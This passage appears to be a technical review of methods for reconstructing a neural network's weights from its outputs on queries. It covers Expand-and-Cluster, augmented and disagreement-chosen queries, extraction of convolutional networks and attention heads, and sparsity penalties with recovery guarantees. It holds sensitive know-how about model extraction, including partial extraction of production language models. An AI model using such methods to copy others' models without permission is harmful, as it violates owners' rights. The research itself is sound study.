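Four neurons lie close to (1, 2) and four close to (3, −1). The last neurons of A and B resemble no other neurons, and the last two neurons of C resemble only each other, because they form a pair that cancels out. If a cluster needs at least three members, only the two correct clusters remain. Each merged neuron takes its weights from the student with the lowest error. If that is student A, which has two copies of the first teacher neuron, the method averages their input weights to get (1.00, 2.00) and adds their output weights.

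In real cases the clusters are less obvious. Expand-and-Cluster starts with every neuron in its own group and repeatedly joins the two closest groups. It stops at the distance that leaves the most large clusters. A cluster counts as large if its size is at least a set fraction of the number of students, so with 20 students and a fraction of 0.8, it needs at least 16 neurons. If the activation function leaves a neuron's sign undetermined, the method first flips the signs of the weights where needed so that a chosen element is always positive. For ReLU, whose neurons can also be rescaled, it compares only the directions of the weights.

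Step 5 is necessary because flipping a ReLU neuron leaves out a linear term. Linear groups in the students supplied this term, but clustering removed them. Linear regression finds the missing term by choosing the weighted sum of the inputs, plus a constant, that brings the new network's outputs closest to the students'.

Martinelli and colleagues found the biases harder to recover than the weights, so they set the biases by training briefly with the weights held fixed. If a merged neuron then ends up with clearly different biases in different students, it is probably a bad cluster, and the method removes it.

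The method repeats layer by layer because a student's deeper layers align with the teacher's only when the error is extremely low, lower than training can usually reach. Once the first layer is recovered, the second becomes the first layer of a smaller problem.

### Planted teachers and trained classifiers

Martinelli and colleagues built 150 difficult teacher networks with one hidden layer, ten for each combination of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 inputs with 2, 4 or 8 hidden neurons. Using students four times as wide, they recovered 118 of the teachers to within rounding error. The recovered network had the right number of neurons in 111 of these cases and up to four too many in the other seven. Recovery became harder as the number of hidden neurons per input rose. For one teacher with two inputs and eight hidden neurons, the students' error was still falling slowly after more than a day of training.

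The team then turned to teachers trained on real images from MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). Each teacher had one hidden layer, and the students were again four times as wide. The team queried each teacher with the images it had been trained on. The table below gives six of the 15 results. Cosine distance measures the difference in direction between a recovered neuron's input weights and the teacher's; it is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The function g is the sum of a softplus and a steep sigmoid, which the team chose because it has no sign or scale symmetry.

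| Teacher's training images | Activation | Teacher's hidden neurons | Recovered size ÷ true size | Average cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | g | 256 | 1.008 | 0.0002 |
| MNIST | tanh | 128 | 1.04 | 0.0001 |
| MNIST | ReLU | 64 | 1.12 | 0.0005 |
| FashionMNIST | softplus | 64 | 1.28 | 0.0015 |
| CIFAR10 | g | 64 | 1.00 | 0.0050 |
| CIFAR10 | ReLU | 64 | 1.92 | 0.0024 |

Ten of the 15 recovered networks had at most 10% more neurons than their teachers. The worst result was for the ReLU network trained on CIFAR10, which was recovered with about 123 neurons instead of 64. Its logits still closely matched the teacher's, and on average it contained near-copies of the teacher's neurons. But someone who did not know the teacher's size could not have identified the roughly 59 surplus neurons.

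The average error can also be low when the method misses a neuron. In one MNIST run with softplus, the average cosine distance was 0.011, but the distance for one neuron was 0.68, so the method had essentially failed to find it.

The queries need not come from the teacher's own training data. Martinelli and colleagues also recovered a 64-neuron teacher trained on digits by querying it with pictures of clothing. The recovered network had 11% too many neurons and an average cosine distance of 0.0002, about as good as when they queried the teacher with digits.

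Their deepest image classifier had three hidden layers of 30 neurons each. They used 50 students, each three times as wide as the teacher, and recovered the network with four surplus neurons in the last hidden layer. The recovered network's error was about a thousand times lower than that of similar-sized networks trained directly from random weights. They also tried the method on a convolutional network, whose neurons apply the same small filter to every patch of an image. Treating each filter as a neuron, they got good alignment in two layers of 16 filters, but describe this result as preliminary.

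### Comparison with pruning

Expand-and-Cluster ends by shrinking a large student, which ordinary pruning can also do. Martinelli and colleagues compared it with three pruning methods on a digit classifier with 128 tanh neurons, starting from students four times as wide. Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights. The lottery-ticket method also deletes small weights, but resets the rest to their starting values before retraining. OTOv2 removes whole neurons by penalising them until they reach zero. To equalise the amount of computation, the team ran each pruning method ten times with different settings and gave Expand-and-Cluster ten students.

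None of the pruning methods reached both a low error and the teacher's size. The two that delete individual weights never removed all of a neuron's weights, though they were not designed to. OTOv2 did remove neurons, but this reduced fidelity. Martinelli and colleagues suspect that as gradual shrinking brings the student close to the teacher's size, the student again becomes likely to get stuck. Expand-and-Cluster does all of its difficult training while the student is still wide. The comparison covers a single teacher, and the pruning methods were built to make networks more efficient to run, so it is evidence only that they are poor at recovering weights.

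### Students that overfit the queries

A student can have a low error on the queries without having found the teacher's neurons. In *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries*, Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) doubled the largest digit classifier in the earlier work from 256 to 512 hidden neurons. They queried this teacher with all 60,000 MNIST training images and trained 30 students with 2,048 neurons each. The average squared error fell to about 0.0001 on the queries but was about 5 on pictures of clothing. Expand-and-Cluster returned only about 82 neurons, which barely resembled the teacher's (their average cosine distance was 0.715).

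The students had overfitted, learning to reproduce the recorded answers without learning the function that produced them. Although the 60,000 queries return 600,000 logits, in principle enough to determine the teacher's roughly 407,000 weights and biases, many of the logits are nearly redundant because images of digits resemble one another. Each student also had about 1.6 million weights and biases, so it could fit the same answers in many ways. The spare neurons that help a student avoid getting stuck also make it easier for the student to overfit.

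Beiser and colleagues conclude that the error on the queries is a poor predictor of recovery, and they propose testing the students on a different kind of image. An experimenter can do this with a real black box because it requires only more queries, not the teacher's weights.

### Queries that vary the hidden neurons' inputs

The usual remedy for overfitting is data augmentation, which creates new examples by altering existing ones. Beiser and colleagues tried several kinds on the 512-neuron teacher, each time expanding the 60,000 images to 180,000 queries:

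| Queries | Recovered size ÷ true size | Average cosine distance | Worst cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images only (60,000) | 0.16 | 0.715 | 0.903 |
| With random rotations | 1.04 | 0.018 | 0.870 |
| With horizontal and vertical flips | 1.02 | 0.020 | 0.874 |
| With noise from −1 to 1 | 0.41 | 0.504 | 0.892 |
| Grid composition | 1.08 | 0.005 | 0.577 |
| With biased noise | 1.00 | 0.00000003 | 0.0000003 |
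| Grid composition with biased noise | 1.00 | 0.00001 | 0.0002 |

Beiser and colleagues say that the standard augmentations bring "little to no improvement", which slightly understates the effect of rotations and flips. Students trained with these recovered most of the neurons well, but they missed at least one almost completely and still did badly on pictures of clothing.

Ordinary random noise makes poor queries because it barely changes the input to a hidden neuron, which is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a bias. When the noise has an average of zero in 784 dimensions, the changes to different pixels largely cancel in that sum. The neuron's output then barely changes from one query to the next, so the queries contain little information about its weights. The most useful queries move the sum back and forth across the bend in the activation function.

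Biased noise avoids the cancellation. Each image gets a brighter copy, with a random number between 0 and 1 added to each pixel, and a darker copy, with a random number between −1 and 0 added to each pixel. Imagine a neuron with 442 weights of 0.05 and 342 weights of −0.05. Noise between −1 and 1 typically changes its weighted sum by about 0.8 in either direction. Brightening raises each pixel by 0.5 on average, which raises the sum by about 2.5, and darkening lowers it by the same amount. The noise still varies from pixel to pixel, so the students can learn the individual weights. The shift would not help with a neuron whose weights added up to exactly zero, but biased noise was enough to recover all 512 neurons in this teacher.

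Too little or too much noise makes recovery worse. When Beiser and colleagues halved the noise range, the average cosine distance rose to 0.358. When they doubled it, the average was 0.015 and the worst neuron was off by 0.87. Too much noise pushes the weighted sums far from the bend, into regions where the activation function is almost flat or straight and many different neurons would give the same output.

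Grid composition makes new images by stitching together nine patches from existing ones in a 3 × 3 layout. A set of D images can produce up to D⁹ combinations, all made of realistic strokes, which helps when there are few original images. In a further experiment, Beiser and colleagues trained teachers with 4 to 512 neurons on only 5,000 digits and built all the queries from the same digits. Without augmentation, they recovered teachers of up to 32 neurons. This is about the most they could expect, because a 64-neuron teacher has 50,890 weights and biases and 5,000 queries return only 50,000 logits. Biased noise raised the limit to 256 neurons, and combining it with grid composition let them recover the 512-neuron teacher.

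In that last case the teacher had about 81 times as many weights and biases as there were original images, which Beiser and colleagues round up to "up to 100 times". The result shows that a small collection of images can be enough to build good queries, but not that a few thousand queries can determine 407,000 weights, because the students still needed 180,000 queries. All these teachers had one hidden layer and used the activation function g. An attempt with 1,024 neurons ran out of memory.

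### Students of the right size with better queries

Goldfeder, Roets and colleagues (2024), in *Sequencing the Neurome*, dispute that the student has to be oversized. They train a group of students with exactly the teacher's architecture and use them to design the queries. In each round, they adjust random inputs by gradient descent to make the students' outputs differ as much as possible. They then run the teacher on these inputs, add its outputs to the training data and continue training. When two students disagree on an input, at least one must be wrong, so the teacher's output rules out some of the remaining possibilities. In an early version, the search found inputs that made all the students' outputs large, which increased the differences between them without revealing anything. Goldfeder and colleagues fixed this by rescaling every student's output to the same total size before comparing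 them.

Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of queries. For a digit classifier with 128 hidden neurons, 550,000 random inputs gave an average weight error of about 0.004, but the largest error was above 3. Choosing the same number of queries by disagreement reduced the largest error to 0.00004. Students the same size as the classifier failed when trained on only the 60,000 original images, with a largest error of 1.06.

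Goldfeder and colleagues used this method to recover teachers several times larger than those of Beiser and colleagues and deeper than those of Martinelli and colleagues. The deepest of these teachers had five hidden layers, or seven layers by their count, which includes the input and output. The recovered networks put every test image in the same class as their teachers did.

| | Martinelli and colleagues | Beiser and colleagues | Goldfeder and colleagues |
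|---|---|---|---|
| Student's width | 4 times the teacher's | 4 times the teacher's | Same as the teacher's |
| Assumed about the teacher | Depth and activation function | Depth and activation function | Full architecture and how its initial weights were drawn |
| Largest teacher with one hidden layer | 256 neurons, 204,000 weights and biases | 512 neurons, 407,000 | 512 neurons, 1.6 million |
| Queries for that teacher | 60,000 | 180,000 | 5.5 million |

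Goldfeder and colleagues present their results as refuting the claim that same-size students inevitably get stuck. The results do refute it as a general rule, and the success rates that Sandbrink and colleagues measured also count against it. But the two methods were tested on different teachers. Goldfeder and colleagues use only networks trained in the ordinary way from standard random weights, on the grounds that training moves most weights only a little. The planted checkerboard teachers do not fit that description. Even on the easier teachers, some students in each group got stuck while others converged, and the method as a whole succeeded at least two thirds of the time in the experiments they report.

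The method struggled when neurons went dead, so Goldfeder and colleagues used LeakyReLU, a variant of ReLU that never switches off completely. The method worked best on networks whose layers narrow gradually, and often failed on those that narrow in the middle and widen again. Some deep, narrow networks were harder to recover than wide ones with many times more weights.

An experimenter who knows the teacher's architecture and can run millions of artificial queries has good reason to try choosing queries by student disagreement first. Expand-and-Cluster suits cases where the layer widths are unknown or where only natural inputs are available, as with recordings from a brain. The two methods could be combined by choosing queries on which oversized students disagree.

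### Recovery from other architectures

Work published in 2026 extends recovery from queries to other kinds of network, mostly without training students. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) recovers convolutional ReLU networks from the points where neurons switch on or off. A convolutional neuron takes input from only one patch of the image, so its recovered weights are zero everywhere else, and the shape of the nonzero region gives the size of the filter. The method infers the rest of the architecture from similar patterns, whereas earlier attacks on such networks assumed the architecture was known. Liu and colleagues identified the architecture correctly for every network they tested, even when the teacher returned only labels.

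In *Beyond Overparameterization*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue against oversized students because the extra width obscures the teacher's weights. They prove that an algorithm can recover every layer of certain deep networks without extra neurons. In these networks, each hidden neuron raises its weighted sum to an even power of at least four, the layers get narrower, and all weights after the first layer are zero or positive. These conditions make the output a bowl-shaped function of the input. The algorithm samples queries from inside the bowl and uses their statistics to find the directions of the first layer's weights. Once it knows one layer, it can work out which queries will produce any desired input to the next.

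The number of queries this takes is a power of the number of inputs, and the exponent grows roughly with the square of the depth. For methods that treat the teacher as an arbitrary polynomial, the exponent grows exponentially with depth. Tang and colleagues also prove that ordinary training of a same-size student can get stuck even on these well-behaved teachers. Their objection to extra width applies to students that keep it. Expand-and-Cluster removes the extra width by merging neurons, but it has no comparable guarantee of success.

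For transformers, the architecture behind language models, exact recovery is still at an early stage. Their main component is attention, which combines information from different positions in a text. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) credits Bhattamishra and colleagues with a method that recovers a single attention unit, or head, using a number of queries that grows with the square of the input dimension. Practical models have many heads in many layers. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) describes its setting as somewhat simplified, with no immediate implications for deployed systems. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues extracted only the hidden dimension and one projection matrix from some production language models.

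### The recovered weights need not be sparse

Expand-and-Cluster recovers the teacher's own weights, and nothing in the method favours weights of zero. A recovered digit classifier with 512 hidden neurons has 401,408 input weights, and if the teacher's neurons have nonzero weights for nearly every pixel, so do the copy's. Recovering these weights would not help someone who already had them and could not understand them. Finding a sparser network with the same behaviour requires penalising individual weights and allowing them to differ from the teacher's.

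## How sparsity penalties choose a network

Many students can fit the same queries, and the penalty C(S) determines which of them has the lowest total loss. The usual penalties are the sum of the squared weights (L2, or weight decay), the sum of their absolute values (L1) and the number of nonzero weights (L0).

### One weight under three penalties

Suppose a weight fits the queries best at the value w*, and moving it to w adds (w − w*)² to the error. With an L1 penalty, the search minimises

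(w − w*)² + λ|w|

For positive w, the slope of this expression is 2(w − w*) + λ, which is zero at w = w* − λ/2. The penalty therefore shrinks the weight by λ/2, or to exactly 0 if w* is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a weight of 1 becomes 0.9 and a weight of 0.08 becomes 0.

An L2 penalty of λw² moves the minimum to w*/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.2, this divides every weight by 1.2 and never sets one to zero. An L0 penalty adds λ to the loss for any nonzero weight, whatever its size. Keeping the weight at w* gives a total loss of λ, and removing it gives w*², so the weight stays at w* if its size is above √λ, or about 0.45, and otherwise becomes zero.

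| Best value without a penalty | With L2 | With L1 | With L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |

An L1 student can thus have the right connections but the wrong strengths. The usual remedy is refitting, which means keeping the zeros that L1 found, dropping the penalty and retraining the remaining weights. This brings 0.9 back to 1. Statisticians call L1-penalised regression the "lasso" and one version of this refitting the "relaxed lasso".

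Refitting the selected weights can't correct a bad selection. Barth and von Petersenn (2025), in *Probabilistic and nonlinear compressive sensing*, review a known weakness in how L1 selects weights. A low λ keeps many irrelevant weights, but a higher λ starts to remove relevant ones before all the irrelevant ones are gone.

L1 remains popular because it works very well on linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs. For these models, the penalised error has no local minima to get stuck in. If a model has p possible weights, of which s are nonzero, and the inputs are random draws from a normal distribution, about 2s·ln(p/s) measurements are enough to find the right ones with high probability. Finding 50 nonzero weights among 10,000 takes only about 530 measurements. Results like this come from compressed sensing, the study of how to reconstruct sparse signals from few measurements.

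Real queries are harder to work with than random ones because their pixels can be correlated. If two neighbouring pixels are equal in every image and the teacher gives each a weight of 0.5, a student with weights of 1 and 0 has the same outputs. The L2 penalty is 0.5 for the even split and 1 for the other student, so L2 selects the even split. The L1 penalty is 1 for both. L0 selects the student that reads only one pixel, which would mislead a reader who wanted to know which pixels the teacher uses.

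### Exact zeros and whole neurons

Ordinary gradient descent rarely makes a weight exactly zero, even with an L1 penalty. *MorphingNet* (2026) describes this problem in symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data. Each unit of a MorphingNet is a piece of the formula, so any unit that isn't exactly zero makes the formula longer. Training with Adam and an L1 penalty left many coefficients small but nonzero. A proximal step solves this by applying the one-weight rule directly. It moves each weight toward zero by a fixed amount, and sets the weight to zero if its size is less than that amount.

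Separate zeros may still leave every neuron with a few connections. A group penalty removes whole neurons by charging for the length of a vector of weights, such as all the weights that leave one neuron:

λ√(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₘ²)

The group then shrinks as a unit. Its length falls by λ/2, or to zero if it was already below λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the outgoing weights (0.05, 0.08) become 0 because their length is 0.094, while (0.6, 0.08) become about (0.50, 0.07). L1 would have set the 0.08 to zero in both cases, but here the second one stays nonzero because the neuron's other outgoing weight is large.

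*MorphingNet* uses both penalties, L1 for single connections and a group penalty for units. In its worked example, the formula needed only one unit per layer, but the smallest network that could be trained to fit the data had six. The extra units helped with training, and the penalties then removed them. Expand-and-Cluster similarly trains a wide student before merging its neurons.

### Learned gates

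The L0 penalty counts nonzero weights, so it doesn't shrink the weights that remain. But gradient descent can't use it directly, because the count changes only when a weight reaches zero, and its slope is zero until then. Trying every subset of the weights is also impractical, since even 100 weights have about 10³⁰ subsets.

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization*, get around this by making the choice random during training. They multiply each weight by a gate between 0 and 1. Each gate has an adjustable number, log α, that makes it more or less likely to be open, and training adjusts this number along with the weights. At every training step, the method draws a value for each gate as follows:

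1. Pick a random number u between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = sigmoid((log(u/(1 − u)) + log α)/β), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is 2/3.
3. Stretch s from the range 0 to 1 to the range −0.1 to 1.1.
4. Replace any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1.

When log α is 0, u values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give gates of 0, 0.5 and 1. The stretching makes exact zeros and ones common, and between them the gate changes smoothly with log α, so gradient descent can adjust log α. The penalty is λ times the expected number of nonzero gates. With these settings, a gate is nonzero with probability sigmoid(log α + 1.6), which is 0.83 when log α is 0 and 0.31 when it is −2.4. After training, each gate takes a fixed value, which is 0 if log α is below about −2.4.

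The penalty depends on the gates, not the sizes of the weights, so it doesn't shrink the weights that remain. It is also the same for a weight of 1 as for a weight of 0.7316, although the second takes more digits to write down.

If all the weights leaving a neuron share one gate, closing it removes the neuron. Louizos and colleagues tested this on a digit classifier with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons. Training reduced it to 219 inputs and hidden layers of 214 and 100 neurons, with an error rate of 1.4%. The second hidden layer kept all its neurons because each of its gates controls only ten weights, while each input gate controls 300 and so adds 30 times as much to the penalty when open. Setting a separate penalty strength λ for each layer left 266 inputs and hidden layers of 88 and 33 neurons, with an error rate of 1.8%. These networks learned from the correct labels,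 so the error rates measure accuracy rather than fidelity to a teacher. But the method works with any measure of error, including the mismatch with a teacher's logits.

People still use the gates when they want a model they can interpret. *Interval and fuzzy physics-augmented neural networks (iPANN and fPANN) for uncertainty quantification* (2026) applies them to networks that describe how materials respond to deformation, on the grounds that many active parameters make the learned response harder to interpret.

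For linear models, Barth and von Petersenn avoided the random draws by proving that the average squared error over all gate settings equals the error with every gate at its average value, plus a term for the gates' randomness. Take a single weight of 1 whose gate is open half the time, with an input of 1 and a correct output of 1. The squared error is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so it averages 0.5. The formula gives the same total, with 0.25 from setting the gate to its average and 0.25 from its randomness. In their tests on linear problems, this method outperformed L1, the relaxed lasso and hard thresholding over a wide range of settings and noise levels. The formula requires the output to be a weighted sum of the gates, so it doesn't apply to a network with hidden neurons.

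### Magnitude pruning and hard thresholding

Iterative magnitude pruning uses no penalty term. The lottery-ticket method, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin introduced in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), repeatedly deletes weights, resets the rest and retrains. Each round removes the smallest 20% of the remaining weights, so ten rounds leave about 11%. Frankle and Carbin found that image classifiers could be cut to 10–20% of their original size or less and still train well. The networks did far worse when the remaining connections were given new random starting values, so the pattern of connections alone did not explain the success. Frankle and Carbin conjecture that large networks are easier to train because they contain more small networks that might succeed. The advantage of oversized students over same-size ones is consistent with this conjecture.

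A weight that pruning deletes by mistake stays deleted. In *Cyclical Pruning for Sparse Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Kuzmin and colleagues address this by repeatedly loosening and tightening the pruning, so that weights removed in one cycle can return in the next.

A weight's size is also an unreliable measure of its importance in a ReLU network, because the rescaling symmetry can make any one weight small. A neuron with an input weight of 0.01 and an output weight of 500 has a hundred times as much effect as one with weights of 0.2 and 0.25, but magnitude pruning would delete its input weight first. *Continual Classification Beyond the Kernel Regime* (2026) uses a better measure to prune a digit classifier from 2,000 hidden neurons to the k most important. It multiplies the size of each neuron's output weight by how much the neuron's activation varies across the data, and rescaling the neuron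 leaves this product unchanged.

Nobody knows how sparse an ordinary image classifier could be, so if a pruning method finds no very sparse network, either the method or the task could be responsible. In *Plant 'n' Seek*, Fischer and Burkholz (2021) removed this uncertainty by hiding extremely sparse solutions to four tasks inside large random networks. They then tested whether leading pruning methods could find equally sparse networks. The methods fell short, so Fischer and Burkholz concluded that sparsity is probably limited by the algorithms rather than the tasks.

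Iterative hard thresholding sets the number of nonzero weights, s, in advance. After every gradient step, it keeps the s largest weights and sets the others to zero. If s is 2 and a gradient step moves the weights from (0.9, 0, 0.3) to (0.95, 0.5, 0.2), thresholding gives (0.95, 0.5, 0). The third weight is removed and the second returns, which ordinary magnitude pruning would not allow. The method also needs less memory, because it never has to train the full network. However, it can get stuck in local minima, and Barth and von Petersenn note that it is sensitive to its starting point and step size.

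### How ReLU rescaling changes the cost

The one-weight calculation treats each weight separately, but rescaling a ReLU neuron can make one of its weights larger and another smaller without changing the function. If the neuron has an input weight of size a and an output weight of size b, rescaling changes both but keeps their product, p = ab. A penalty therefore leads training towards the a and b that minimize it for a given p.

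The L2 cost is a² + b². Since (a − b)² can't be negative, this cost is at least 2ab, which equals 2p, and it reaches that minimum when a and b both equal √p. The L1 cost is a + b, and the same argument applied to √a and √b gives a minimum of 2√p. The derivation also works for a neuron with several inputs if a is the length of the input weight vector for L2, or the sum of the input weights' absolute values for L1.

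Splitting the neuron into two copies whose products, p₁ and p₂, add up to p leaves the L2 penalty unchanged, since 2p₁ + 2p₂ = 2p, but always raises the L1 penalty, from 2√p to 2√p₁ + 2√p₂. For p = 4 and an even split, the L2 penalty stays at 8, while the L1 penalty rises from 4 to about 5.7. Merging duplicates therefore lowers the L1 penalty but doesn't change the L2 penalty.

The networks for |x| show what this means for a student. The table below gives each one's lowest cost after rescaling, with no charge for biases:

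| Student | Hidden neurons | L2 cost | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six-neuron network | 6 | 16 | 12.6 |
| The same without the pair that cancels | 4 | 4 | 5.6 |
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2ReLU(x) − x, with a direct connection | 1 | 5 | 3.8 |

An L2 penalty removes neurons that cancel each other, but it doesn't distinguish the four-neuron student from the two-neuron one. L1 does distinguish them. However, if the student is allowed a direct connection, both L1 and L0 favor the unfaithful one-neuron copy, and only L2, the weaker penalty, keeps the teacher's two kinds of neuron.

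If every weight in a linear model is written as a product uv, the L2 penalty u² + v² has a minimum of 2|uv| for a given weight. Minimizing it is therefore equivalent to using an L1 penalty on the weight itself, which favors sparse solutions. *Continual Classification Beyond the Kernel Regime* uses this sparsity bias.

### Choosing between functions that fit the same queries

Rescaling also affects which function the student computes between the queries. Suppose that the teacher returns 0, 0, 1 and 3 for inputs of 0, 1, 2 and 3. One neuron fits these exactly, and so do two:

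2ReLU(x − 1.5) and ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2)

At x = 1.5, the first network outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.5. Both have an L2 penalty of 4, again excluding biases, but the L1 penalty is 2.8 for the first and 4 for the second. If the teacher is the second, two-neuron network, an L1 penalty selects the wrong function, and the experimenter would need another query between 1 and 2 to discover the error.

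Nakhleh and Nowak (2025), in *Global Minimizers of ℓᵖ-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*, analyse this choice for a family of penalties. For networks with one input and one hidden layer, they penalise each neuron by p raised to a power q, where p is the product of the absolute values of its input and output weights. They do not penalise biases or a straight-line term. L2 corresponds to q = 1 and L1 to q = 1/2. Among students that fit all N queries exactly, those with the lowest total penalty have at most N − 2 neurons for any q strictly between 0 and 1, but can have arbitrarily many at q = 1.

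If q is small enough, the student with the lowest penalty also has the fewest neurons of any exact fit. The threshold depends on the data, and Nakhleh and Nowak know of no efficient way to compute it. But if no more than two queries in a row bend the curve in the same direction, as in the four-query example, every q below 1 is small enough, so L1 also gives the fewest neurons. They prove a similar result for several inputs, where a small enough q gives the fewest nonzero input weights and biases. But that penalty raises each weight to the power q separately, so it no longer matches an ordinary L1 penalty.

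These theorems are about the lowest possible value of the objective, and training may not reach it. In small experiments, penalties with q = 0.4, 0.7 and 1 all gave sparser networks, earlier in training, than weight decay or no penalty. With the strongest penalty, q = 0.4, training reached the true minimum number of neurons on a one-input problem.

Including biases in the penalty changes the comparison again. In the four-query example, it raises the L2 penalty to 7.21 for the one-neuron student and 7.30 for the two-neuron student, so L2 now selects the smaller one. Nakhleh and Nowak cite a 2023 proof by Boursier and Flammarion that penalising biases in this way gives the sparsest fit for one-input networks, if the data meet a restriction on how many consecutive points can bend the same way. The choice of whether to penalise biases can therefore determine how many neurons a student ends up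 with, though in many training programs it is made for convenience.

### A recovery guarantee for sparse ReLU networks

A penalty that prefers small networks does not by itself guarantee finding the teacher. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2017), in *Recovery Guarantees for One-hidden-layer Neural Networks*, showed that for suitable activation functions the squared error is bowl-shaped close to the teacher's weights, which helps only a student that is already near them. *On Learnability via Gradient Method for Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) covers oversized students with a sparsity penalty. As λ shrinks, the best penalised student comes arbitrarily close to the teacher's weights, and a modified form of gradient descent can find it if the student is wide enough. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Local Linear Recovery Guarantee of Deep Neural Networks at Overparameterization*, studied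 a weaker form of recovery because it is easier to analyse in deep networks.

In *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks*, Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci (2025) prove what they describe as the first guarantee for recovering the sparse weights of a ReLU network. The teacher has one hidden layer, a single output and no biases, and at most s of its hidden weights are nonzero.

Fitting a ReLU neuron is difficult because its input weights determine both which queries turn it on and how large its output is when it is on. Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci separate these effects by listing the possible activation patterns, each of which records the queries on which a neuron is on. Once the pattern is fixed, the neuron's output is an ordinary weighted sum.

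For example, if the queries are 1, −2 and 3, a neuron with a positive input weight is on for 1 and 3, and one with a negative input weight is on only for −2. Keeping the input where each neuron is on and writing 0 elsewhere gives two columns, (1, 0, 3) and (0, −2, 0). If the teacher computes |x|, its outputs are (1, 2, 3), which equal 1 times the first column plus −1 times the second, so the weights (1, −1) describe the teacher completely.

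In general, the problem becomes y = Aw, where y lists the teacher's outputs, A has one column for each combination of a pattern and an input, and each entry of w is an input weight multiplied by its neuron's output weight. The squared error is now convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. Since w is also sparse, methods from compressed sensing can be applied.

The drawback is the size of the list. With 50,000 queries and 100 inputs, neurons that read only two inputs have up to 495 million patterns, and neurons that read three have about 400 trillion. The list would be far longer if the neurons were not sparse.

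The algorithm is iterative hard thresholding, which repeats the update

w ← H(w − ηAᵀ(Aw − y))

The difference Aw − y is the student's error on each query, and multiplying it by Aᵀ gives the gradient. The number η is the step size, and H keeps the s̃ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The theorem has these conditions:

- The inputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
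- The list contains every pattern that the teacher's neurons could have.
- Every pattern is on for at least a fixed share of the queries.
- Any two patterns differ on at least a fixed share of the queries.
- The search keeps more weights than the teacher has, with s̃ at least 32(β/α)² times s.

A sparse change of length 1 in w moves the outputs by a squared distance of at least α and at most β. If α is above zero, two different sparse sets of weights can't produce the same outputs, so the teacher's weights are unique. Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci prove that, with high probability, the teacher's weights are unique and the algorithm converges to them. The number of steps it takes grows only with the logarithm of the precision required, and its memory use grows in proportion to the number of nonzero weights.

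The fourth condition is demanding because, if weights can take any value, a complete list includes neighbouring patterns that differ on a single query. The proof's appendix deals with this in two ways. The first restricts the teacher's hidden weights to −1, 0 and 1. The second allows any hidden weights but restricts the output weights to −1 and 1, and draws random patterns until the list very probably includes the teacher's.

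The guarantee also requires a very large number of queries. The paper's lower bound for α is positive only if 2s̃ + s is less than the fourth root of the number of queries. Because s̃ must be at least 32s, that sum is at least 65s. A teacher with one nonzero weight would therefore need more than 65⁴ queries, or about 18 million, and one with ten would need about 179 billion. The true α may be much larger than the bound, so the algorithm may need fewer queries in practice than the proof requires.

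### Tests on planted networks

Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci built sparse teacher networks with 100 inputs and recorded their outputs on 50,000 queries, far fewer than the theorem requires. They gave each student the teacher's architecture and number of nonzero weights. In a real black-box search, the experimenter would have to choose these by comparing fidelity at several sizes. Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci compared hard thresholding with magnitude pruning that deleted only 10% of the weights per round.

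They measured fidelity as a peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where a gain of 10 decibels means a tenfold lower squared error. For a teacher with ten hidden neurons, ten outputs and a budget of ten nonzero weights, hard thresholding reached 48.67 decibels in 3 seconds, and magnitude pruning reached 24.81 in 28 seconds. The typical error was about 0.4% of the teacher's largest output for hard thresholding and 5.7% for pruning. Hard thresholding was also usually better in the other planted tests, though its lead was less consistent for teachers with ten outputs than for those with one.

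In the experiments, the student starts with one random pattern per hidden neuron instead of the full list. After the first pass through the data, it recalculates the patterns from its current weights at every step. These updates are essential. With ten hidden neurons and 500 nonzero weights, students that updated their patterns at least every four steps reached 161 decibels, the limit of the computer's precision. Updating every five steps gave 37 decibels after 100 steps, but reached 161 with more training. Students that kept their ten random patterns throughout reached only 20 decibels. The theorem covers a fixed, complete list, so it doesn't explain why updating a short list works so well.

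If the student's outputs match the teacher's to the limit of precision on 50,000 queries, that is good evidence that the student has found the teacher's weights. It is much less clear that a student at 48.67 decibels has found them, because the ratio compares only outputs.

Hard thresholding also did well on digits, where the networks learned from the correct labels. It found a network with one hidden neuron connected to one pixel that distinguished 0s from 1s with 98.85% accuracy, while magnitude pruning did no better than chance. On all ten digits, with ten hidden neurons and 1,000 nonzero weights, hard thresholding reached 88.7% accuracy and pruning reached 77.7%, but hard thresholding took three times as long. When the networks learned to reproduce a single image, pruning improved as the starting network got wider, while hard thresholding did about equally well at every width.

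### Tanh teachers and dense teachers

Barth and von Petersenn showed that, in theory, L0 compression can recover the weights of tanh networks with any number of layers. With unlimited data and outside certain exceptional cases, the best compressed student has the same weights as the teacher, up to the usual symmetries. This result builds on Fefferman and Markel's uniqueness theorem.

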